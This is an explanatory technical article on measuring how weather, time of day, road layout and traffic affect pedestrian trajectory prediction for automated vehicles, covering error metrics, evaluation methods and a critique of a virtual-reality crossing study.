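# How weather, time of day and road layout affect pedestrian trajectory prediction for automated vehicles

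## What pedestrian trajectory prediction is and what counts as context

Pedestrian trajectory prediction forecasts where a person on foot will be over the next few seconds. It uses the positions that sensors have recorded so far and, in some methods, information about the surroundings. Service robots, surveillance systems and crowd planners use it, and so do automated vehicles, which have to slow down before a person is in front of them. Pedestrians made up 23% of the 1.35 million road deaths in the World Health Organization's 2018 report, a figure that *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) gives as its motivation.

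Early methods used hand-written rules. The social force model of 1995, for instance, treated pedestrians as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles. Since about 2016 most researchers have instead trained neural networks on recorded pedestrian paths. With both kinds of method, snow, darkness, a wide road or fast traffic can change the size of the error.

### From sensors to a driving plan

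Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb of a two-lane street while an automated vehicle approaches from 40 metres away at 36 km/h, or ten metres a second. It will reach her in four seconds.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a series of separate software modules that work in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street many times a second. A detector finds the woman in each scan and puts a box around her. A tracker links the boxes from one scan to the next into her track, a list of positions with times. The prediction module extends that list several seconds into the future. The planning module then chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of her, and the control module turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

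The perception module passes little information to the prediction module. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on merging perception and prediction in one network, lists position, velocity, acceleration and distance as typical. If the tracker places a pedestrian 30 centimetres too far into the road, the predictor starts from the wrong position and can't correct it because it doesn't receive the image.

Newer systems train the stages together. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), these end-to-end systems keep an internal structure but tune all of it to improve the final driving plan. They often still output an explicit forecast of other people's movement. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, one large model takes in camera, lidar and radar data, and a slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, shows it outputting "agent predictions" alongside driving actions.

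### Window, horizon and the question of crossing

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, write the task as a function:

$$\hat{Y}_i = f(X_i,\; X_{\text{others}},\; S)$$

$X_i$ is the past track of pedestrian $i$, $X_{\text{others}}$ is the tracks of the people nearby, $S$ is information about the scene, such as a map or an image, and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the forecast path. Many predictors do not use $S$, and the simplest use only $X_i$.

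The observation window is the stretch of past movement that the predictor receives, and the prediction horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. Much of the research uses the ETH and UCY recordings, five scenes of people walking on campuses and in pedestrian zones, usually with eight past positions (3.2 seconds) and twelve future ones (4.8 seconds). Studies of road crossings often use shorter spans. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) uses 1.6 seconds of observation and a 2.4-second forecast, and *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2021) uses one or two seconds for each. Errors grow with the horizon, so an error in metres means little unless the horizon is also given. In the example of the woman at the kerb, the vehicle travels only the first 24 of its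 40 metres during a 2.4-second forecast.

Unlike trajectory prediction, crossing-intention prediction outputs a yes or no, or a probability, for whether the pedestrian will step into the road. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) point out that most papers on "intention prediction" forecast the crossing, which is an event that a camera can record, rather than the intention, which is a state of mind. A pedestrian may want to cross but wait for a gap in the traffic, in which case the intention is yes, the action is no, and the trajectory is a point at the kerb. These predictors typically receive about half a second of video and forecast an event one to three seconds away. A correct "yes" gives the planner a warning but no position, so it cannot replace a trajectory.

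### The constant-velocity model as yardstick

The simplest predictor assumes that a pedestrian will keep the present speed and direction. If $p_t$ is the latest position and $p_{t-1}$ the one before, the forecast $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

The constant-velocity model has no parameters to train and uses no scene information. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still applies it to people on straight paths.

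The constant velocity model became the standard baseline because it proved hard to beat. In 2019 Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that it outperformed the neural networks of the time on the ETH and UCY scenes. Four years later Uhlemann and colleagues tested five networks, all but one of them newer, on the same scenes. With each network limited to a single forecast per person, none did better than the constant velocity model. Those scenes contain only pedestrians, most of whom are already walking. The model fails when a person stands still and then sets off, as happens at the kerb, because it predicts that she will stay where she is.

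### Measuring the error of a forecast path

Suppose the woman steps off the kerb just after the forecast begins. Because her observed track shows her standing still, the constant-velocity model predicts that she will stay there for the whole two-second horizon.

| Time ahead | Forecast distance into the road | True distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 0 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
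| 1.5 s | 0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and truth over the $T$ forecast steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert^2}$$

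For the woman, ADE is (0.1 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.7) / 4 = 0.8 metres and FDE is 1.7 metres. The squared errors average 1.015, and the square root of that gives an RMSE of 1.01 metres. A forecast that missed by 0.8 metres at every step would have the same ADE, but its FDE and RMSE would fall to 0.8 metres. RMSE exceeds ADE whenever the errors are uneven, because squaring gives the large ones more weight.

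Papers define these measures differently under the same names. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines ADE and FDE with squared distances, which would change the woman's FDE from 1.7 to 2.89. Some software calculates RMSE by averaging over the separate $x$ and $y$ coordinates rather than over distances, which gives 0.71 metres instead of 1.01 for the same forecast. Kalatian and Farooq describe their measure as the RMSE of the difference between predicted and true coordinates, which fits either method. These differences don't affect comparisons within one paper, but they may make comparisons across papers invalid.

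Averages also hide rare failures. If the forecast for each of nine people walking steadily has an ADE of 0.1 metres, and the woman's has an ADE of 0.8 metres, the mean ADE for the ten is 0.17 metres. Avineri and colleagues therefore count the forecasts whose error exceeds one metre. The woman's forecast exceeds that threshold on FDE but not on ADE.

Many predictors produce several possible paths for each person, since the woman might wait, stroll or hurry. The usual scores for such a set are minADE and minFDE, which take the error of the best path and ignore the rest:

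$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\text{ADE}_k \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\text{FDE}_k$$

Suppose a predictor gives three possible paths for a pedestrian. One leaves her at the kerb (ADE 0.8 metres), one has her set off at once at 1.4 metres per second (0.95), and one stays 10 centimetres ahead of her true path throughout (0.1). The predictor's minADE is the lowest of these errors, 0.1 metres, however likely it rated that path. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, warn that minADE falls as the number of paths grows, and papers commonly use up to twenty. Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction to the constant-velocity forecast, drew twenty paths and scored the best one. The average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random angles contained no information about where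 anyone was going. A planner can't choose the best path this way, because it isn't known in advance which one will be closest to the true path.

Researchers often measure error in image pixels when a dataset consists of dashcam video without distance measurements. The same error in metres covers more pixels when the pedestrian is closer to the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways error of half a metre spans 50 pixels for a person 10 metres away and 12.5 pixels for one 40 metres away. Errors for nearby pedestrians therefore count for more in a pixel average. If a dataset's night clips showed people closer to the car, its pixel errors would be larger at night even if the forecasts were just as accurate in metres.

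### Scoring a yes or no

Crossing forecasts need other measures. Let TP be the number of people whom the model correctly forecast to cross, FP the false alarms, FN the crossings it missed and TN the people it correctly forecast to stay. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \quad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

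If 20 of 100 people at the kerb cross and a model predicts 18 crossings, 12 of them correctly, its accuracy is 86%, precision 67% (12 of 18), recall 60% (12 of 20) and F1, which balances precision and recall, 63%. A model that always predicted "no" would have 80% accuracy but zero recall. In *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a missed crossing the more serious error for collision avoidance, so recall is the first figure to check. They also report AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser.

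Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the share of people in the sample who cross. If a smaller share cross in snow, all three will differ between snowy and clear days, even for a model that separates crossers from non-crossers equally well in both.

### What counts as context

A contextual variable describes the scene rather than the pedestrian's own past movement, though the field often uses the term more broadly. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe a scheme that groups contextual cues into those about the pedestrian, other people and vehicles, and the static surroundings, so even the direction of a person's gaze can count as context. Weather and light fit awkwardly into this scheme because they affect all three.

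Grouping context into environment, road and traffic is more useful for explaining what makes forecasts worse. The environment covers snow, rain, fog and darkness. The road covers the number and width of lanes, a median (the strip that separates the two directions of traffic), a marked crosswalk and a signal. Traffic covers the speed and flow of vehicles and the motion of the ego-vehicle, which carries the sensors and makes the forecast. Flow determines the gaps between vehicles. At 600 vehicles an hour, one passes every six seconds on average, and the woman must decide whether that is enough time to cross. Kalatian and Farooq varied factors from all three groups in virtual reality: weather, time of day, road type, lane width, speed limit and vehicle arrival rate. The speed limit could count as road or traffic, but it belongs with traffic because it affects pedestrians mainly through vehicle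 speed.

### Three routes from context to error

A condition can make a forecast less accurate even when the predictor has no input for it. For example, the constant-velocity model has no variable for snow, but its error may well rise in snow.

Weather and road layout may change how people move. On a slippery road the woman might hesitate, set off later or shorten her steps, and on a wide one she might pause at the median. Avineri and colleagues cite evidence that walking speed, hesitation and the gaps people accept all differ between marked and unmarked crossings. A model that does not account for these differences can mispredict a person's path even when its sensors have tracked them perfectly.

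The condition may instead degrade the track. In the dark, a detector may find the woman late, lose her for a few frames or place her bounding box inconsistently from frame to frame. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) cites earlier findings that detectors perform worse at night and sometimes mistake pedestrians for background. With the constant-velocity formula, small position errors grow over the prediction horizon, because the formula uses the latest position as the starting point and again in every step. Over twelve steps, an error of 10 centimetres in that position becomes 1.3 metres. Late detection shortens the track, leaving the predictor with one or two positions instead of the usual eight.

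Predictions may also suffer because the training data lacked the condition. A neural network reproduces the patterns in its training examples, and engineers call a difference between those examples and the conditions of use distribution shift. Most crossing research relies on two dashcam datasets, JAAD and PIE. Takken and You counted three night clips among JAAD's 347 and none in PIE. Predictors that work from images are the most vulnerable, because a dark street changes every pixel they receive. Darkness affects a predictor that uses only coordinates indirectly, through changes in how people walk and how well the tracker follows them. The constant-velocity model avoids this problem because it has no training data.

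All three can occur on the same snowy night, but they need different fixes: a behaviour model that accounts for weather, better sensors, or more varied recordings. Researchers cannot tell from a larger error in snow alone which fix would help. They need comparisons that change one factor at a time.

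## How the effect of a single condition is measured

If 97% of the samples in a test set are daytime crossings with an average error of 0.30 metres and 3% are night crossings with an average error of 0.60 metres, the overall error is 0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.309 metres. This is only 3% above the daytime error, although the night error is twice as large. Ranking predictors by overall error can also favour the wrong improvement. A team that cut the night error to 0.30 metres would lower the overall error by 0.009 metres, and would rank below a team that only cut the daytime error by 0.01 metres, which would lower the overall error by 0.0097 metres.

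Sometimes the test data doesn't include the condition. The public driving dataset nuScenes contains 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its training and validation sets have 850 scenes, including 99 at night and 165 in rain. The benchmark in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) originally used 85 of these 850 scenes, none at night or in rain.

Researchers have four ways to isolate the effect of a condition. They can report the error separately for each condition, remove an input from the predictor, divide the error among several factors with SHAP values, or change the condition themselves and keep everything else fixed.

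### Reporting the error by condition

In stratified evaluation, researchers sort the test samples by condition and average the error within each group. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) does this with dashcam video from a dense South Asian city. The researchers gave four predictors half a second of past movement and scored their 1.5-second forecasts by mean squared error in squared pixels.

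| Predictor | Day | Night | Pedestrian and car do not interact | Pedestrian and car interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIETraj | 2190 | 2294 | 1561 | 4127 |
| MTN | 1633 | 1704 | 1328 | 2668 |
| BiTraP | 339 | 310 | 249 | 610 |
| SGNet | 330 | 301 | 227 | 581 |

Night raised the error of PIETraj and MTN by 4 to 5% and lowered that of BiTraP and SGNet by about 9%. Interaction with the car at least doubled the error of all four. Bokkasam and colleagues attribute the night result to the models' inputs, since BiTraP and SGNet use the box around the pedestrian, while the other two rely heavily on visual features. That is plausible, but they also scored BiTraP and SGNet on the best of 20 forecasts and the others on a single forecast, so inputs are not the only difference between the two pairs. Human annotators drew the boxes, so the night figures leave out most of the effect of darkness on pedestrian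 detection.

A stratified result shows how hard a condition is for one predictor on one set of recordings. It combines all three routes to error, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Dividing pixel errors by the pedestrian's height in the image partly corrects for distance from the camera.

The measured effect also depends on how the data were labelled. In the paper that introduced the *nuScenes* dataset (2019), object detection scores fell by 36% at night for a lidar method and by 55% and 58% for two camera methods, but only slightly in rain. The annotators labelled a scene as rainy if there were drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was falling, so the rain group may contain many easy scenes. They also found objects harder to label at night, so part of the measured drop may come from labelling errors.

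### Removing an input

An ablation removes an input from a predictor to measure how much its error grows. In *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) describe one they ran at Bosch on pedestrians recorded in southern Germany. Every version of their network received the pedestrian's past motion. Eight versions covered all combinations of three further inputs: the distance to the ego-vehicle, the direction of the head and body, and a map of roads, pavements and zebra crossings. They trained 60 networks for each combination and kept the best.

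With motion alone, the average displacement error (ADE) at a four-second horizon was 2.48 metres, and adding the map cut it by 0.29 metres to 2.19. When the network already had the other two inputs, adding the map cut the error by only 0.17 metres, from 2.29 to 2.12, probably because those inputs already carried some of the same information. Herman and colleagues trained each version from scratch, because blanking an input of a finished network gives it data unlike anything in its training, and that alone may raise the error.

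An ablation measures how useful it is to know the condition, whereas stratified evaluation measures how hard the condition is. The two can disagree completely, as in these invented errors for two towns:

| | Clear day | Snow, predictor has no weather input | Snow, predictor has a weather input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A: people slip, stop and turn back at random | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Town B: everyone walks a fifth slower | 0.30 m | 0.36 m | 0.30 m |

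An ablation that shows no effect is not evidence that a condition is harmless. In town A, pedestrians are harder to predict in snow, but removing the weather input doesn't change the predictor's error, because knowing that it is snowing doesn't reveal which way a person will slip. In town B, removing the input increases the error by 0.06 metres, and the predictor that has the input is no worse in snow than on a clear day.

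The measured effect also depends on whether the network can use the input. Avineri and colleagues gave a recurrent network, which processes a track step by step, two kinds of context: the time to collision with up to nine vehicles and the crossing zone in which the pedestrian stood. When they fed these values in directly beside the positions, ADE rose from 0.21 to 1.56 metres. A second network, which first compressed the context into a few numbers, reached 0.205 metres with the same information. The coding of the inputs may partly explain the rise, because empty vehicle slots contained a zero, which as a time to collision would mean an immediate impact. Because the two networks also differed in size and the two kinds of context were always added together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either kind.

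### Dividing the error with SHAP values

The value of the Bosch map changed with the inputs that were already there. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint effort among its participants, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the factors could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

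$N$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of factors that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the error when only the factors in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take a predictor with these invented errors:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.26 m | 0.29 m |
| Snow | 0.32 m | 0.37 m |

Two factors can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. Snow raises the error by 0.06 metres when added first and by 0.08 metres when added after night. Night raises it by 0.03 metres when added first and by 0.05 metres when added after snow.

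$$\phi_{\text{snow}} = \tfrac12(0.32-0.26) + \tfrac12(0.37-0.29) = 0.07 \qquad \phi_{\text{night}} = \tfrac12(0.29-0.26) + \tfrac12(0.37-0.32) = 0.04$$

The two values, 0.07 metres for snow and 0.04 for night, add up to 0.11 metres, the whole rise from a clear day to a snowy night. Snow alone would add 0.06 and night alone 0.03, a total of 0.09. The other 0.02 comes from their combination, and the formula splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only the two values therefore can't tell that snow and night add more together than they do separately.

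Six factors with two settings each have 64 combinations, and few datasets contain them all. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) estimates Shapley values for a trained model by filling in the missing combinations. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out that the result depends on whether researchers divide the model's output or its error among the factors. Dividing the output might show that snow shortens the forecast path, while dividing the error shows how much snow adds to the error. Kalatian and Farooq divided the error in their virtual-reality study and found that snow contributed most to it.

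A SHAP value also depends on what replaces a dropped factor, which may be a fixed baseline such as clear weather or random draws from the dataset. If the software changes "snow" to "clear" for a crossing that took place in snow, only the network's weather input changes, and the person's recorded path stays the same. The SHAP value therefore describes how the network responds to its weather input, which is closer to an ablation than to the prediction error that would have occurred if the same person had crossed on a dry road.

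A small SHAP value doesn't prove that a factor has no influence, because the network may not have learned to use it. Makansi and colleagues found that neighbouring people and vehicles contributed almost nothing to forecasts on three standard datasets, but that neighbouring players contributed clearly in networks trained on basketball data.

The values may also change from one training run to the next. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, trained the same vehicle predictor five times from different random starting points and calculated which surrounding road users reduced its error. Repeating the calculation on one trained network gave similar results, but the five networks agreed with each other little more than they would by chance. Results may be steadier for a snow input that appears in thousands of samples than for a single neighbouring car, but a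 ranking from one trained network, such as Kalatian and Farooq's, still needs repeating with several.

### Changing the condition on purpose

In a controlled experiment, researchers set the condition themselves. Kalatian and Farooq had 180 people cross a virtual street while the weather, light and traffic changed between rounds. Because they chose the weather, snow could not coincide by accident with a busier street or an older group of pedestrians. The system recorded positions directly every tenth of a second, so darkness did not degrade the track. The experiment therefore isolates the way people move, but it can't show whether they would move that way on real ice with a real car approaching.

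Driving simulators can isolate a condition's effect on the sensors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied the weather settings of a simulated scene and found that fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effect on detecting and locating objects. If the simulated pedestrians follow the same script in fog and in sunshine, such an experiment cannot show how weather affects their behaviour.

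Researchers can edit a real recording to change the weather or light while keeping the pedestrians' movements the same. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) adds fog, low light and rain to a clear view in different combinations and compares a detector's F1 score across the edited versions. *LightSim* (2023) describes a way to turn recorded streets into three-dimensional models and change their lighting. To measure the effect on trajectory prediction, researchers would run the detector and tracker on the original and edited video, pass both tracks to the same predictor and compare each forecast with the path the person took. The difference between the two errors, in metres, is the part of the effect that comes from the sensors. It leaves out changes in behaviour, because people in a daytime video edited to look like night still walk as they did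 by day. It is also only as realistic as the edit. A useful check is to compare the error on edited night video with the error on real night video from the same street.

To measure how a condition's absence from the training data affects prediction, researchers can re-split a dataset so that the condition appears only in the test set.

### Confounding, matching and regression

Confounding occurs when a condition comes together with something else that also affects the error, as with the night scenes in nuScenes. In the split used by *PreSight* (2024), at least 66 of the 99 night scenes are from Singapore. *DualCross* (2023) lists 383 of the 850 scenes as from Singapore and 751 as daytime, so at most 42% of the day scenes can be from Singapore. Comparing night with day therefore partly means comparing Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, with Boston. The night scenes also contain very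 few objects.

Comparing average errors by day and by night can suggest an effect of darkness that doesn't exist if the two sets of samples come from different mixes of roads. Suppose a model's error is 0.40 metres on main roads and 0.20 metres on side streets, both by day and by night. If 80% of the night samples and 20% of the day samples come from main roads, the average error is 0.36 metres at night and 0.24 metres by day. The night average is 50% higher only because more of the night samples come from main roads.

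Individual cases show the same problem. Takken and You examined night clips in which crossing forecasts failed. In one, a pedestrian approached the road so fast that a crossing seemed certain, and every human assessor judged it wrongly. In another, a person in Madrid was waiting for a traffic light, but neither the models nor the assessors had that information. A stratified evaluation would attribute both errors to night conditions.

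In matching, researchers pair each night sample with a day sample that is similar in road type, city, crowding and other respects, then average the differences in error within the pairs. In the example with main roads and side streets, matching on road type gives the correct answer of zero. *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (I)* (Marzban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents matching for cases where researchers have measured every confounder. If the night recordings also came from an older camera and nobody noted this, matching can't correct for it. Matching also fails when night samples have no comparable day samples, for instance if every night sample comes from one city and every day sample from another.

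Regression uses all the samples at once. Researchers calculate the error $e_i$ of each sample and fit an equation such as

$$e_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{night}_i + \beta_2\,\text{main road}_i + \beta_3\,\text{crowding}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where night and main road are 1 or 0, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the extra error at night for samples that are alike in the other respects, provided that the effects really do add up in this way.

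The estimated effect of a condition depends on which other variables the regression holds constant. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026) regresses traffic density on weather at urban intersections in peak hours, using 1,840 rainy and 7,681 clear stretches of driving video. After adjustment for the time of day and the number of objects in view, density was 0.036 lower in rain (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.047). But the number of objects in view is close to a measure of traffic density, so holding it constant may have removed part of the effect. The same problem exists for pedestrians. If snow makes people walk more slowly, and slower walking changes the prediction error, then a regression that includes walking speed removes this behavioural effect from the estimate for snow. Leaving speed out gives the whole effect.

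### Counting independent crossings

Test sets often look larger than they are, because researchers cut many overlapping samples from each track. Avineri and colleagues moved a 20-position window forward one position at a time, so neighbouring samples share 19 positions. Their 59,095 test samples come from a fifth of the pedestrians at one intersection, at most about 420 people, with an average of at least 140 samples each. Kalatian and Farooq similarly cut 58,654 samples from 3,276 crossings.

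If each person supplies $m$ samples and the correlation between the errors of two samples from the same person is $\rho$, then $n$ samples carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 140$ and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 59,095 samples are worth about 840. A calculation that treats them all as independent makes the margin of error about eight times too small.

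The bootstrap avoids this if it resamples whole tracks. Herman and colleagues drew 500 tracks with replacement from their 500 test tracks, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the scores varied. They also warn against comparing the separate intervals of two predictors to decide which is better. Both predictors are tested on the same pedestrians, so their errors are correlated, and the interval should be calculated for the difference between their errors.

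The number of crossings a comparison needs depends on how much the error varies between crossings. The Bosch results allow a rough estimate of this variation. At a two-second horizon, the network with all inputs had an ADE of 0.95 metres, with a 50% interval from 0.93 to 0.97. A 50% interval extends 0.67 standard errors to each side of the mean, so the standard error is about 0.03 metres. Multiplying this by the square root of 500 gives a standard deviation of 0.67 metres per track, or 70% of the mean. For a daytime error of 0.30 metres, the same ratio gives $\sigma = 0.21$ metres.

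To detect a difference $\delta$ between two conditions with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent crossings.

| Difference in error to detect | Crossings needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 70 |
| 0.05 m | 277 |
| 0.03 m | 769 |

If only 3% of crossings happen at night, a random sample needs about 9,200 crossings to include 277 at night. The Bosch team's 74 hours of recording yielded about 6,500 tracks of people crossing a road. Deliberately recording at night therefore takes much less recording time. A test set that copies the proportions of the full dataset, as the Bosch one does, has the same small share of rare conditions.

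Repeated crossings by one person provide less information than the same number of crossings by different people. But when each person crosses under both conditions, the comparison is within the same person, which removes the differences between fast and slow walkers.

### Reporting the large errors

Two conditions can have the same average error but pose very different dangers. For example, the mean error is 0.30 metres if 100 forecasts in rain each miss by 0.30 metres, and also if 98 of 100 forecasts at night miss by 0.26 metres and the other two miss by 2.26 metres. A vehicle that stays one metre from the forecast path would avoid every pedestrian in rain but could hit two at night.

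The mean error and the share of very large errors can also change by different amounts. Avineri and colleagues retrained their position-only network with a rule that penalised large errors more heavily. The network's ADE fell by 9.5%, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, while the number of samples with an ADE above one metre fell by 35%, from 247 to 161. Researchers who compare conditions should therefore report the share of errors above a stated threshold, or a high percentile of the errors, alongside the mean.

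Large errors are rare, so measuring them takes more data. The 247 cases are overlapping samples and may come from only a few pedestrians. The 277 crossings are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 metres in the mean error, but too few to estimate accurately how often large errors occur. If none of them produces an error above one metre, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.1%, or about one crossing in 92.

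## A virtual-reality experiment that compared six context variables

Public driving recordings contain few crossings between intersections, and researchers can't repeat a recorded crossing with snow added. Kalatian and Farooq therefore simulated such crossings in virtual reality. They were interested in crossings like the one in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in 2018. The official investigation found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

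### The virtual street

Between April and September 2018, 180 people took part at a university, a public library and other sites in the Toronto area. Each put on a headset and stood on the pavement of a virtual street that had a marked crossing but no signal. Cars approached, and the participants crossed when they felt it was safe. The cars braked for anyone in the road, at up to 3 metres per second squared. Every tenth of a second the system logged the person's position, head direction and distance to the vehicles. The trajectory study uses 3,276 of these crossings and six context variables:

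| Group | Variable | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather | clear, snow |
| Environment | Time of day | day, night |
| Road | Road type | one-way, two-way, two-way with median |
| Road | Lane width | 2.5, 2.75 or 3 m |
| Traffic | Speed limit | 30, 40 or 50 km/h |
| Traffic | Arrival rate | 530, 750 or 1,100 vehicles an hour in each lane |

The lowest arrival rate averages one vehicle every 6.8 seconds, which matches off-peak traffic on a downtown Toronto street. The highest averages one every 3.3 seconds, which matches peak traffic on the same street.

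The simulator also varied the mix of automated and human-driven cars, the minimum time gap between cars and the smoothness of their braking. The nine variables allow more than 8,700 combinations, from which Kalatian and Farooq selected 90 scenarios. Each participant received 15 of these at random, and adults crossed in each one twice. The researchers selected the scenarios to estimate waiting time at the kerb precisely, without requiring the variables to be uncorrelated. The 90 scenarios also cover at most 90 of the 324 combinations of the six context variables. Snow may therefore be correlated with, for example, a high speed limit.

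It is unclear whose crossings the trajectory study contains. Of the 160 people who completed at least one crossing, 47 were children or teenagers. Some of the teenagers realised that the cars always braked for them and stepped in and out of the road to make the cars stop and start. *DeepWait* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2019), an earlier analysis of waiting times from the same experiment, excludes the young participants because their reactions were too unpredictable, and keeps 2,463 adult crossings. Adding all 705 crossings that the 47 could have made gives only 3,168, so the trajectory study's 3,276 must include some crossings that the earlier analysis discarded, and probably some by children. Participants drew their scenarios at random, so unpredictable behaviour would raise the prediction error in snow and in clear weather alike.

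### How the network combines movement and context

Kalatian and Farooq call their predictor Aux-LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. The forecast takes three steps:

1. The recurrent layers receive the pedestrian's recent positions $(x, y)$, head direction $o$ and distance to the vehicle $d$, ten times per second of observation. They compress this sequence into a list of numbers, $H$.
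2. The network appends the context variables, $C$, to this list. These stay the same throughout a crossing.
3. Dense layers, in which every number influences every unit of the next layer, convert the combined list into the future positions.

$$H = \text{LSTM}(x, y, o, d) \qquad \hat{Y} = \text{Dense}(H, C)$$

Training minimises the squared distance between forecast and true positions both after the dense layers and directly after the recurrent layers. Minimising it after the recurrent layers forces them to produce a usable forecast without the context, and the dense layers then adjust that forecast.

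The researchers used two kinds of prediction task. In the time-based tasks, the network observes one or two seconds of a crossing and forecasts the next one or two. In the distance-based tasks, it observes the pedestrian crossing the first 30, 50 or 70% of the lane and forecasts the rest.

For comparison, the researchers trained a plain LSTM on the same sequences without the context variables. They set aside 20% of the data for a final test. They used eightfold cross-validation on the rest to choose the settings of both networks, such as the number of layers, training each network on seven parts and measuring its error on the eighth.

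### Test errors with and without context

The test errors are RMSE values in metres.

| Observed | Forecast | Without context | With context | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | next 1 s | 0.280 | 0.261 | 7.0% |
| 1 s | next 2 s | 0.412 | 0.364 | 11.6% |
| 2 s | next 1 s | 0.308 | 0.271 | 12.2% |
| first 30% of lane | rest of crossing | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.7% |
| first 50% of lane | rest of crossing | 0.302 | 0.283 | 6.4% |
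| first 70% of lane | rest of crossing | 0.280 | 0.233 | 16.7% |

Context lowered the test error in all six tasks, by 2 to 5 centimetres in five of them. Kalatian and Farooq report a gain of 2% for the 30% task, but their figures give 0.7%, or about 2 millimetres. The test set has about 650 crossings. If the error varies between crossings as much as it did in the Bosch recordings, where the standard deviation was about 70% of the mean, each figure in the table has a standard error of about 1 centimetre. In that case, the 2-millimetre gain is indistinguishable from zero, but the 4.8-centimetre gain on the two-second forecast is unlikely to come from the choice of test crossings alone.

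Context may not have produced the gain, because Aux-LSTM has the dense layers and the additional training target as well as the six variables, and the other network has none of these. A cleaner ablation would train the full architecture from scratch without the context, as the Bosch team did with its map. The study also has no constant-velocity baseline, so it is unclear how much either network improves on assuming that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

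Kalatian and Farooq also varied the sequence inputs, and the results give a sense of how much the error moves for other reasons. These are validation errors, in metres, for the two-second forecast:

| Sequence inputs | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.434 | 0.214 |
| Position and head direction | 0.310 | 0.228 |
| Position and distance to vehicle | 0.393 | 0.255 |
| All three | 0.280 | 0.175 |

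Context halved the validation error when the network had only positions, and cut it by 37% when the network had all three inputs. Head direction and distance to the vehicle therefore evidently carry some of the same information as context. In the network with context (right-hand column), adding head direction alone raised the error slightly and adding distance alone raised it by 4 centimetres, but adding both lowered it by 4 centimetres. Extra information should not have these effects, and the most likely cause is chance variation in training and tuning. That variation is about as large as the test gain from context on the same task.

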